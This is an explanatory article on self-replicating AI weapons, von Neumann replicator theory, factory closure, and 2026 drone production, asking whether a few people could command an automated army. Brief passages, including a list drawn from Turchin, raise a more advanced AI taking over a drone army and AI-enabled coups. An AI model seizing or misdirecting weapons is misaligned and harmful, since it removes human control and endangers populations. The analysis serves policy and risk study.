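# Self-replicating AI weapons and the control of an autonomous army by a small group

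## The scenario and the two claims inside it

Self-replicating AI weapons are hypothetical armed machines that could make working copies of themselves, or that largely automated factories could build in growing numbers. The political worry is that a very small group of people could direct an army of these machines alone, because it would have no human soldiers who might refuse an order.

In this scenario, a country has a stock of armed drones and ground robots, and the plants that assemble them. Robots do nearly all the work in the plants and depots, while AI systems schedule production and steer the machines in the field. Some of the output is used to build more plants, so the force grows faster every year. A handful of people give the orders, perhaps a president and two advisers, or the executives of the firm that wrote the control software. If they order the machines to surround the parliament,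 they don't need a battalion commander to agree, and mechanics can't hold up the operation by staying home in protest. No country is publicly known to have such a force.

### Weapons, armies and copies

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A person still activates it and normally decides where and when. Usage varies. In a February 2026 interview, CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei speaks of weapons that "fire without any human involvement". Read literally, his phrase excludes a drone that picks its own target after a soldier launches it towards a trench, but the definition above includes it.

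An automated army is an armed force in which machines do the fighting and most of the support work that soldiers do now. Autonomous weapons alone do not make an army automated. A brigade with ten thousand self-guiding drones still depends on people to charge batteries, load munitions and drive lorries, and those people can stop working.

A system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that can also make copies. A robot arm that assembles a second arm is not self-replicating if the second arm cannot assemble a third.

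"Replication" of AI weapons can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in speed and in what they require. One is building another physical machine, with its own airframe, motors, battery, sensors, chips and explosive. Each copy uses material and energy, and every part has to be made or obtained.

Copying software onto another computer is fast and costs almost nothing, but it adds no motor or warhead, so it can enlarge a force only by capturing machines that already exist. Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a draft paper from about 2018, imagines attackers who seize cars with autopilots, home robots and civilian drones. He also argues that a virus able to turn a standing robot army on people could be very simple, and writes it out as a loop of three instructions: find a human, kill the human, repeat. The virus would be simple because the machines must already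 have the flight control and image recognition that these instructions rely on.

A force can also grow explosively when factories build more factories, even if none of its weapons can copy itself. Turchin lists this among six developments that could make drones cheap, because a large factory that can build robots could also help to build new factories. As an invented example, suppose a plant makes one million drones a year, so that it needs ten years to make ten million. If every plant also builds another plant each year without making fewer drones, there are one, two, four and eight plants in successive years, and total output reaches 7 million drones after three years and 15 million after four. Whether any real plant could do this is a separate question.

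### Production and command

The scenario combines two claims: that weapons could multiply with little human labour, and that a few people could direct the resulting force without needing the consent of many others. The first is about production and the second is about command, and either could be true even if the other were false.

| | Many people share command | A few people command |
|---|---|---|
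| Workers in ordinary factories make the weapons | Armed forces today, including those that buy drones in bulk | A ruler buys millions of autonomous drones from ordinary plants and directs them from one control room |
| Weapons or factories multiply with little labour | A replicating force that moves only when a ministry, a general staff and a legislature all agree | The full scenario |

A small group with an army from conventional factories is the easier of the two mixed cases to picture. Turchin found small camera drones on sale for 30 dollars in 2018, so ten million of them would cost 300 million dollars. They would be useless as an army, since they fly for about ten minutes, reach a kilometre or two and carry no weapon. If adding range, a warhead and on-board targeting raised the price a hundredfold, the fleet would cost 30 billion dollars. That is still below the 100 billion that Turchin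 takes as a safe upper limit on what a superpower would spend on such a weapon. The hundredfold increase is a guess, and it leaves out bases, transport and spares. Even so, a rich state would not need self-copying machines to own a very large drone fleet. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in 2023, belongs in the table's upper row despite its name, because it bought drones in quantity and involved no self-copying machine.

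In the opposite case, a large institution controls a replicating force. A state could own factories that build factories and still require several offices to approve each operation. Such a force might start an arms race or do terrible damage through an error, but its size would not change how many people had to agree before it was used.

The two claims affect each other. If production needs a large workforce, the workers have some power over whoever commands the army, because they can stop supplying batteries and replacement machines. Automated production removes that power. How much this matters depends on how long the force has to last. A group that plans to take a capital in three days can do it with the machines it already has, but a group that plans to rule for twenty years or fight a long war has to replace its losses.

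### Early statements of the idea

Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) is a short story about the production half of the scenario. After a nuclear war between the Soviet Union and an American-led bloc, automated underground factories that once made atomic projectiles make "claws", small bladed robots that hunt by warmth. People stay away from the factories. The claws repair themselves but do not build one another. By the time of the story, the factories are sending up models that the officers on the surface have never seen.

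The soldiers in the story give the claws no orders. Each man wears a tab whose radiation disables any claw that comes near, and the claws attack a man who loses his tab, whichever side he is on. Dick therefore imagined weapons that multiply with almost no labour and that nobody controls, a possibility the table leaves out. This danger differs from control by a small group, though the same factories could lead to either.

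*The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, by the economist Noah Smith (2014), argues that control by a small group depends on the cost of robot armies. In a passage reproduced by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Smith dates the end of popular power to the day when robot armies become more cost-effective than human infantry. From then on "the few will be able to do whatever they want to the many", and their rule, unlike Stalin's or Mao's, would survive a shift in public opinion. He contrasts this with the age of the gun, which, in the summary given by First Things' *The New Gunpowder* (2014), was also an age of people power. The argument does not require robots that build robots. It is weakest in relying on a single cost threshold, because winning a battle, holding a street and watching a city for years are different jobs, and a machine that is more cost-effective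 than infantry at the first may be hopeless at the others.

Turchin came at the matter from the study of human extinction, with a list of ten situations bearing on how a drone army might come into being or into use. Four of them give somebody a reason to build one:

- an arms race which, like the nuclear one, produces far more weapons than victory would require
- a world war for global rule, whose winner needs weapons that can also police the planet
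- small states and terrorist groups that each build drones for local fights
- a power that wants to reach militants in remote places

Three more assume that the army already exists. In the first, hackers or an accident set it off. In the second, a more advanced AI takes it over. In the third, a program as short as the three-line loop is enough to misdirect it. The other three are background conditions: failed states multiply, stray drones reach civilians far from any battlefield, and weapons improve faster than a society learns restraint.

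None of the ten has a commander turning the army on his own country, which is the central scenario in Smith's essay. Turchin was estimating how many people could die, which hardly depends on how many give the order. He put the chance of extinction by drone swarm at about 1 percent, without showing a calculation, and thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a wider catastrophe such as a world war. His paper mentions self-replicating drones as entries in a table of possible types, alongside sniper drones and jumping landmines.

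The best-known recent warnings come from Dario Amodei, whose company sells AI to the American military. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026, describes a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, controlled locally by powerful AI and coordinated across the world by an even more powerful AI. He thinks such a swarm could defeat any military and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around. He defines powerful AI as systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and thought it might be only one or two years away but might take considerably longer. He says little about how the drones would be produced, except that AI research could speed up their manufacture. He writes that his main fear is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that "one or a handful of people could essentially operate a drone army" because they would need nobody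 else to carry out their orders. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

A month later the fear had become part of a contract dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, and the defence secretary declared it a supply chain risk. Within hours, Amodei asked CBS News viewers to suppose "an army of 10 million drones all coordinated by one person", or by a small set of people, and said that concentrating power to that degree does not work. He argued that human soldiers belong to a chain of accountability based on the assumption that each of them uses common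 sense.

In the same answer, he said that the United States may need such a fleet one day because its adversaries will have one. He asked for a conversation first about "who is holding the button and who can say no", not for a ban. His figure of ten million is an illustration, not a forecast. He also said that today's AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, so by his own account the scenario is some way off, although a group willing to tolerate many mistaken killings might not wait for reliability.

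According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to obtain rules that would hurt open models, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks has accused it of fearmongering to sway regulators. Both accusations concern Anthropic's warnings in general and don't address how many people an automated army would need.

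Amodei considers two serious objections. Nuclear weapons might deter anyone from using a drone army for conquest, and other countries might counter drones with their own. He replies to the first that powerful AI might find ways to track nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, though he admits this may not be feasible. He replies to the second that the defence would need comparably powerful AI, so the outcome would depend on who has it. The essay makes another point that seems stronger than either reply. Even if several powers hold each other in check, each could still use its machines against its own population, which has no comparable AI to defend itself.

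### Who the few might be

"A small group" can mean people in very different positions, and a safeguard that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

Programmers who write or update the control software could hide instructions in it. They command no troops and own no factories, so they depend on secrecy until they act and on nobody else reading the code closely. Hackers outside the organisation depend on the same things but have less access to the software.

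Company executives have more resources, since AI companies hold the data centres and the expertise. Amodei ranks these companies fourth among the actors he worries about, though he concedes that it is awkward for him to say so. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and many of the steps they would have to take towards an armed takeover would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He suggests that they publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware privately. The production claim matters a great deal here, because a company without an arsenal would have to make one or steal one.

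Officers already have weapons, but a colonel who wants to march on the capital today needs several thousand people to join him. If his unit consists of machines that obey his codes, he needs far fewer people, but he still faces every unit whose codes he does not hold.

A head of state already has lawful command of the force, so he needs no break-in or secret factory. Amodei's ranking reflects this by putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of less democratic countries that merely host large data centres. He writes that democracies have safeguards against using the army on their own people, but that a government might get around these safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. A 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought examines AI-enabled coups, which are illegitimate seizures of state power in which AI systems do work that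 once needed many human supporters. Either a sitting leader or a rebel can attempt one.

The obvious safeguard against a disloyal programmer or a hacker is a machine that obeys only its lawful commander, but that machine will also carry out a coup if the commander is the one planning it.

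## What a machine needs in order to copy itself

The production half of the scenario needs a machine, or a whole factory, that can build another of its own kind. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann described what such a machine would have to contain. Many people thought it impossible, and *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, lists some of their arguments. One is that a car plant can make cars but no number of cars will ever make a car plant, so machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. Another is that a self-copying machine would need a complete description of itself, and because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

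### Von Neumann's scheme

His machine has four components:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine from a description of it, as long as the right parts are at hand
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description without acting on it
- a controller, C, which runs the other two, puts the new description into the new machine and switches it on
- a stored description, on something like a paper tape, of how to build A, B and C

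*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) puts the scheme in symbols. Write d(X) for the description of a machine X, and D for A, B and C joined together. Given d(X), the constructor builds X, the copier produces a second d(X), and the controller joins the two results:

(D, d(X)) → (X, d(X))

X can be any machine that the constructor is able to build. If the tape describes D itself, the line becomes

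(D, d(D)) → (D, d(D))

and there are now two machines, each with its own tape and each able to repeat the process.

The tape avoids the endless regress because it describes A, B and C but not itself. The machine uses the tape twice. The constructor reads it as instructions and builds the new body. The copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and separately copying it for their offspring. Freitas and Gilbreath report that Thatcher showed in 1970 that a machine doesn't need a complete tape, because it could hold a partial description in its wiring and infer the rest.

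A machine needs both a constructor and a copier to replicate itself. A constructor alone can build a second constructor, but the new one has no description to build from, and a copier alone produces only more descriptions. Computer programs that copy themselves do only the copier's job. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that such programs duplicate a description, while the means of production are fixed laws of the system they run on.

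The constructor also builds whatever the tape describes. Freitas and Gilbreath compare this to a viral infection, in which a virus with no machinery of its own makes a cell produce virus particles until the cell bursts. A factory that could copy itself could therefore switch to making weapons if its instructions were changed and its tools and materials allowed it. Whoever could change the instructions would decide what the factory made.

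### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann first imagined his machine afloat among spare parts. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes his description of "a practically unlimited supply of these parts floating around in a large container". The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape specifies, and throws it back if not. When it has the right part, it looks for the next one and joins the two.

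Von Neumann found this picture too informal to convince a determined sceptic, so he moved to a grid of squares, where he could prove mathematically that a machine can copy itself. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours. The machine builds by extending a "constructing arm" into an empty region of the grid and switching squares into the required states. It has no weight, uses no fuel and never runs out of raw material, because the grid always has more empty squares.

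The proof therefore shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but not how much time, energy or machinery it takes. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the machine is supplied with the floating parts, which are already fairly sophisticated. In their extreme example, "reproduction" is very easy for a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. The significance of any claim that a machine has copied itself depends on how finished the parts were when the machine received them.

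### Closure

Engineers measure how fully a system can copy itself by its closure, the share of the parts, materials, energy and information for its copies that it can supply itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide these requirements into matter, energy and information. The table lists four requirements because it splits matter into making the components and obtaining the materials they are made of. The drone plant is an invented example.

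| Closure of | Test | How a drone plant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Can the system make every component it contains? | It moulds its own airframes but buys its chips |
| Materials | Can it obtain and refine every substance those components need? | It has no source of lithium for batteries |
| Energy | Can it supply enough power, in the right form? | It runs on a public grid that others can switch off |
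| Information | Can it direct every step without outside help? | Engineers have to reprogram the robots for each new model |

Besides passing these tests once, the system must make enough of each part, fast enough. A plant that produces one good motor a week cannot equip a thousand drones a week.

Closure of parts is hard to achieve because, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* states, a fully closed factory has to make every component of itself and every tool that makes those components. Freitas and Zachary give a test for whether this chain ever ends. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, the tools for making them add 500 new kinds, the tools for those add 250, and so on. The total approaches 2,000, and closure is possible. If each round adds as many new kinds as the round before, the list never ends. Including chips raises the total sharply because making them requires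 lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), and those machines need lenses, lasers and very pure chemicals.

The industrial economy as a whole does pass the test for parts. It makes all the machines that make its machines, with millions of people directing it. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

### The lunar factory of 1980

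The NASA study tried to design a small one for the Moon, where keeping human workers would be dangerous and expensive. A rocket would land a "seed" of 100 tonnes, which would unfold over a year into a disc about 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt the soil into slabs of basalt for the floor, and mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the site. Inside, a chemical plant would use hydrofluoric acid to separate the soil into useful elements, a fabrication plant would turn these into parts, and robots would assemble the parts into machines under a roof of solar cells. Each working year, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes the design as either fully autonomous or steered from a distance.

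Freitas and Zachary call their numbers crude estimates. They chose 100 tonnes partly because it equalled about four Apollo payloads and partly because a former head of NASA had used the figure in public. They did not calculate it from what closure requires. They estimated that the factory would need from about half a megawatt to 11.5 megawatts of power. The description of the whole factory came to 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card, so storing the tape in von Neumann's scheme is now the least of the difficulties.

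The fabrication plant would make its non-electronic parts with casting equipment and laser cutters. Freitas and Zachary expected that 4 to 10 percent of the mass might have to come from Earth, at least at first. They called these imports "vitamin parts", since a body needs vitamins in small amounts and cannot make them. The imports would probably include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The 4 to 10 percent range is uncertain because it was based on studies of space factories that did not copy themselves.

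If every seed makes one copy a year after a first year of setting up, there are 512 seeds after ten years, with a total mass of 51,200 tonnes. If all the machines work together on each new unit, so that it joins in sooner, Freitas and Zachary get an output of about a million tonnes a year at the same date. That is roughly twenty times as much, and the only difference is how the machines share the work. After 18 years, output reaches 4 billion tonnes a year, about the annual industrial output of humanity at the time. Both calculations assume that nothing runs short.

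### The import bill

If a 100-tonne seed doubled in mass ten times and 4 percent of all new mass had to come from outside, it would grow to 102,400 tonnes and need about 4,100 tonnes of outside supplies.

| Doubling | Mass afterwards (tonnes) | New mass (tonnes) | Imports for this doubling (tonnes) | Imports so far (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 5th | 3,200 | 1,600 | 64 | 124 |
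| 10th | 102,400 | 51,200 | 2,048 | 4,092 |

A 100-tonne system that makes 96 percent of its own mass still needs 4,092 tonnes from outside to double ten times. The tenth doubling uses about half of that, and an eleventh would need another 4,096 tonnes. If 10 percent of the mass has to come from outside, the upper end of Freitas and Zachary's range, the ten doublings need 10,230 tonnes.

Suppose the supplier can deliver no more than 100 tonnes of imported parts in each doubling period. The first five doublings go as planned. The sixth needs 128 tonnes of parts but gets 100, which is enough for 2,500 tonnes of new machinery. From then on, the fixed supply of one essential part makes growth linear instead of exponential. The system adds 2,500 tonnes per period, however large it is, and by the end of the tenth period it has reached 15,700 tonnes instead of 102,400.

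The weight of the imports can also understate their importance. If the imported four percent includes all the chips, none of the new machines will work without it. A supplier who stops those deliveries stops the growth completely, although the machines already built keep running.

Later designers leave closure incomplete because nearly full closure is far easier to reach than full closure, according to Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. Chip-making equipment is heavy to launch, and copying it would take up much of a young industry's effort. The four NASA researchers would start with 7.7 tonnes of diggers, refineries, printers and robots that cannot copy themselves. By their list of masses, about 390 kilograms of this, or 5 percent, is electronics, which is close to the share in the example above.

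The second generation of machines would be made of poor "mongrel alloys", weigh two and a half times as much as the first for the same work, and use electronics from Earth. Later generations would gradually improve, and the share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90 percent in the third generation to 100 percent in the sixth. Over about 20 years, people would have to land between 12 and 41 tonnes from Earth on the Moon, depending on the pace.

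In the model by Metzger and colleagues, the mass of electronics imported to the Moon grows exponentially along with the industry there. Within a few decades even the chips alone cost too much to launch, so the Moon needs its own lithography machines. Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" because each generation builds something more advanced than itself and different sites specialise, as on Earth.

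All of this is modeled in a spreadsheet, and the results depend heavily on practical details such as manufacturing speed. The 3D printers on sale at the time laid down 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that speed, one generation of machines might need ten years to make the next, so the plan relies on casting and other methods to reach about one kilogram an hour.

Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, relies on imported electronics throughout. In his simulation, four robots on an asteroid become 3,000 within 12 years. They make frames, legs and covers from local material with nineteenth-century methods, but the seed package includes several thousand finished circuit boards from Earth, and no new robots can be built once these run out. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, describes a different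 way to reduce launch mass, in which a 10-tonne seed grows to 100 tonnes before it makes its first copy.

These designers worry about imports because every kilogram has to travel by rocket. A factory on Earth can have its chips delivered by lorry, so it has little reason to attempt full closure unless somebody threatens to cut off the supply. A small group that wants an army would find it much easier to buy the difficult parts than to learn to make them, but it would then depend on the sellers. Freitas and Gilbreath thought that ordinary automation might also produce a self-replicating system, because a country's industrial base, if fully automated, would be one for all practical purposes.

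### What builders have copied so far

Physical demonstrations of self-replication began in the 1950s with toys. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* mentions two, Penrose's chains of wooden blocks and Jacobson's trains on a model railway. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, gave his blocks hooks and catches. Loose blocks stayed single when he shook them in a tray, but once he added a linked pair, the shaking made others link up in the same arrangement. The pair copied only the way its two blocks were joined. Penrose supplied the loose blocks and provided the energy by shaking the tray by hand.

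Robots later did the same with more complicated blocks. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University described a robot made of four stacked cubes. Each cube held a motor, magnets and its own control program, and could swivel along a diagonal cut. The tower bent down, picked up cubes from fixed feeding points and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People kept the feeding points filled with finished cubes.

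In 2025, Lipson's later group, at Columbia University, published work it called "robot metabolism." The modules were bars that could lengthen and shorten and had magnetic ends. Robots made of these bars grew by attaching more of them and could replace damaged ones. This growth and repair relied on a supply of bars that already contained everything they needed to move.

The newest demonstration, *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same laboratory. Each module has two hinged triangular segments, two small motors, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets. Three modules make a crawling "trilobite" and five make a "seal". A parent robot crawls to loose modules nearby and docks with them one by one. The new modules then fold from a flat arrangement into the shape of the parent, and a programmed twist breaks the magnetic link between the two bodies. The researchers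 call this budding because the parent keeps all its original modules and the offspring consists entirely of new ones.

A person steered the parent throughout with three commands (forward, left and right) and judged by eye whether each docking had worked. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body shape but give no failure rate. They have not tested whether the offspring can make a third robot, so they have shown self-assembly of a duplicate but not yet self-replication.

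In all these machines, as is normal in the field, the parts were more complicated than the act of joining them. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) lists four ways robots could build copies, including several parents working on one copy and a half-built robot helping with its own construction. In all four, new modules come from an outside supply.

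RepRap, an open-source 3D printer project that began at the University of Bath in 2005, produced machines that print many of the plastic parts for further printers. The owner buys the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembles the printer by hand, whereas Lipson's robots do their own assembly but make none of their parts. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that printing in plastic, metal, glass and ceramic could serve as a universal constructor.

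Ordinary machine tools come closer than any of these to making all their own parts. A workshop with about a dozen different machines, such as lathes and milling machines, can make nearly all the parts of a second workshop. The work requires skilled people to guide the cutting and assemble the parts, as well as outside power and metal.

Xenobots, the remaining case, are clumps of living frog cells less than a millimetre across. In 2021 their makers reported that xenobots swimming among loose frog stem cells pushed the cells into piles, some of which grew into new xenobots that could do the same. The process stopped after a few generations, though a computer-designed body shape made it last longer. The copies did make further copies, but the researchers supplied living cells, which are far more complex than any robot module and do most of the building themselves.

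### Molecular replicators and gray goo

A much smaller kind of replicator has drawn more public attention. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves atom by atom. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, though the chemicals feeding them would run out long before then. He called replicators that escape control and consume living things "gray goo".

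Drexler later changed his mind about how molecular manufacturing would work. By 2004 he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", and in a paper that year with Chris Phoenix he argued that self-replicating machines are needlessly complicated and inefficient. He preferred a desktop factory, with specialised tools fixed in place and conveyor belts between them. Such a factory could multiply production quickly, but its tools could not leave it and run on materials from their surroundings. He thought arms control was a far greater issue than accidental spread. Someone could still build a free-living replicator on purpose, if such a machine is possible at all. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the laws of chemistry rule out such machines, and Drexler disputed this.

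No laboratory has built a microscopic machine that can copy itself from simple chemicals. Bacteria show that such copying is possible, but they evolved, and nobody knows how to build one from scratch. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial Life*, wrote that no one had yet demonstrated an artificial cell able to produce and maintain itself.

Drexler's point about efficiency also applies to large machines. A drone that copied itself would have to carry a refinery, a chip plant and an assembly line along with its warhead, or return to a base that had them. The NASA seed weighed 100 tonnes, and one-thousandth of that is still 100 kilograms, more than most small drones can lift. It makes more sense to keep the heavy equipment in a building and use it to make drones that cannot reproduce. A more ambitious factory would also copy itself. Gershenson and Čejková use the term "maker-replicators"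 for systems that copy themselves and also manufacture other goods. If replication ever matters in war, it will probably be factories that replicate rather than drones.

### From ore to an armed robot

No publicly demonstrated machine comes close to copying an armed robot from raw materials. To copy a ground robot with a gun, a system starting from ore, oil and sand would have to refine steel, aluminium and copper, make magnets for the motors and chemicals for the batteries, produce chips and camera sensors, and manufacture propellant and ammunition. It would then have to assemble and test the robot, and build a second set of its own production equipment. Zhang's seal starts when most of this work is already done, with five finished modules within crawling distance.

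The gaps are unlikely to close at the same speed. Human steering is probably the easiest to remove. Zhang and colleagues are already working on replacing the operator with sensors and software, and better AI helps directly with recognising parts, planning an assembly and correcting mistakes. Software helps much less with the equipment. Making chips requires a chip plant, however good the software is, and chips are the item that designers in this field most often plan to import. AI could therefore soon run factories without people while self-replication from raw material stays decades away.

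A small group that wants an army can avoid nearly all of the problem of making machines that copy themselves by buying chips, motors and explosives from firms that already make them. The difficulty of full self-replication is therefore less reassuring in this scenario. The group's remaining constraints are how long its suppliers will keep selling and how many workers it still needs to turn the parts into weapons.

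## How fast weapons could be made with few or no workers

An army does not need weapons that copy themselves if the industry that supplies it can expand on its own. Taken together, the world's industries already make all their own machines, but they still need people to do it. How fast an owner could build up an army depends on how quickly the industry adds capacity, and the fewer workers it needs, the less the owner depends on other people. Small attack drones are a good test of both speed and labor needs because two countries at war already make them by the million.

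### Drone output in 2026

Most published figures are for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Few of these drones are autonomous, though an autonomous version needs nearly the same parts and a better processor.

Ukraine built about 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025, according to RUSI, a defence institute in London. Figures for 2026 are mostly plans or estimates of capacity. In January, *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) reported a claim by the country's security council that more than 160 companies could make over 8 million FPVs a year. In July the plan was 7 million, according to Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom* (2026), a Polish report that draws on Reuters. In November Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former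 member of parliament, gave a figure of 8 to 9 million in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). A procurement figure is better evidence that output rose. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports the ministry's announcement on 11 October that drone deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025. Although the headline refers to production, the ministry counted the drones it bought, not those that factories made.

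In Russia, the first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, claimed in June 2026 that industry could supply more than 15,000 FPVs a day, or about 5.5 million a year. He said in Kommersant's *Мантуров* that it made that many in a month in 2023. Ukraine's defence ministry thinks Russia plans more than 7 million for 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). Both sources have reasons to give high numbers, since Manturov is promoting his own industry and Ukraine is asking for aid. If Manturov is right, Russian capacity grew thirtyfold in about three years, doubling roughly every seven months. This growth took a great many workers, and the industry minister said in July that defence plants were running at full load in three or four shifts, as Lenta.ru's *Российский министр рассказал о выпуске миллионов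 беспилотников* (2026) reports.

China makes most of the world's civil drones, but no reliable public count of its armed drones exists. It exported 3.27 million drones in 2022 and 4.95 million in 2025, according to *민간 드론 세계 80%, 中 '저고도 경제' 10년내 시장 규모 70조원* (최, 2026). It exported more than 2.4 million in the first half of 2026, about 25 percent more than a year earlier, according to customs data in yam News' *大陸無人機稱霸全球市場 上半年出口逾240萬架、年增25%* (2026).

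Guesses about how many military drones China makes or could make differ by a factor of 200,000. Defense-Aerospace's *China’s Expanding Drone Arsenal Reveals Strength of Civil-Military Integration* puts output near 20,000 a year, based on thin evidence from public tenders and satellite images. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* reports that a representative of the arms firm Poly Technologies spoke of a single government order for almost a million. Martin Feldman and Gene Keselman, in an article summarised by Asia Times, think civilian factories could retool within a year to make a billion armed drones annually. The Ukrainian drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk says China could make 4 billion, in an essay by Noah Smith that DeLong (2026) reposts in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*. The two highest numbers are estimates of capacity, and nobody has observed output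 near them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the whole world made about 16 million drones of every kind in 2025.

American output is far smaller. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, and in September 2026 it announced plans for about 60,000 more after a second competition (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). In June the makers had shipped only about 3,000 (Tech Times, *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target*, 2026). By 25 August they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 on order (Roblin, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, 2026). Larger totals sometimes count other equipment. The Pentagon announced in November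 that it had sent Central Command more than 25,000 "unmanned systems and counter-drone capabilities", but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists only about 1,300 attack drones and over 24,000 defences against drones.

Azhnyuk puts the cost of a Ukrainian FPV drone at 400 to 500 dollars, compared with about 4,000 for an artillery shell. The Pentagon's target price starts at 5,000 dollars per drone and should fall to about 3,000, according to *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, a release in Alaska Native News. The ban on Chinese parts probably explains much of the difference between the Ukrainian and American prices.

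### From parts to a finished weapon

Machines make most of a small attack drone's components, but people assemble them. The table shows the usual division of work, which varies by plant.

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Cut it from carbon-fibre sheet | Load the sheets and check the pieces |
| Motors | Wind copper wire around the cores | Fit magnets in smaller plants, test samples |
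| Circuit boards | Place the chips and solder them | Refill the machines and repair rejects |
| Battery | Make the cells | Join the cells into packs in many plants |
| Final assembly | Little | Mount the motors, solder wires, fit the camera and antenna |
| Software and testing | Check the electronics | Load the software and fly the drone |
| Acceptance | Little | Inspect the drones for the army |
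| Warhead | Produce and fill the munition | Attach it, often near the front |

Assembly stays manual partly because designs change so often. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, according to UA.News. The drone that won the first American competition trails up to 20 kilometres of optical fibre, so jammers have no radio signal to block. A plant that had just automated the assembly of radio-controlled drones would need new equipment to make the fibre-optic model, while a worker who solders by hand would need an afternoon's instruction.

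Inspection can also delay deliveries. As of late August, three of the American programme's suppliers had shipped drones, but none had been formally accepted.

If final assembly and testing take two hours of labour per drone, a plant making 10,000 drones a month needs about 125 workers. The two-hour figure is a guess, and it leaves out everyone who makes the parts. A small group could perhaps find 125 people it trusts, but making 10 million drones a month would take about 125,000 workers, or about 12,500 if nine-tenths of the work were automated.

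### Steady output and exponential output

A factory that makes only weapons produces the same number every month, and its owner's stock grows until losses match production. Output grows only if some of the effort goes into building more factories.

Suppose a plant could build another of its own size in *c* months if it did nothing else, and it uses a share *s* of its capacity for this. Total capacity then doubles about every 0.69 × *c* / *s* months. If *c* is 4.3 months and half of capacity goes into building new plants, the doubling time is about six months. A higher share means faster growth but fewer weapons in the meantime.

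The example below starts with 10,000 finished drones a month and assumes that output doubles every six months. Over five years, output doubles ten times and so rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

| Time | Weapons only | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After 1 year | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| After 3 years | 10,000 | 80,000 | 640,000 |
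| After 5 years | 10,000 | 320,000 | 10,240,000 |

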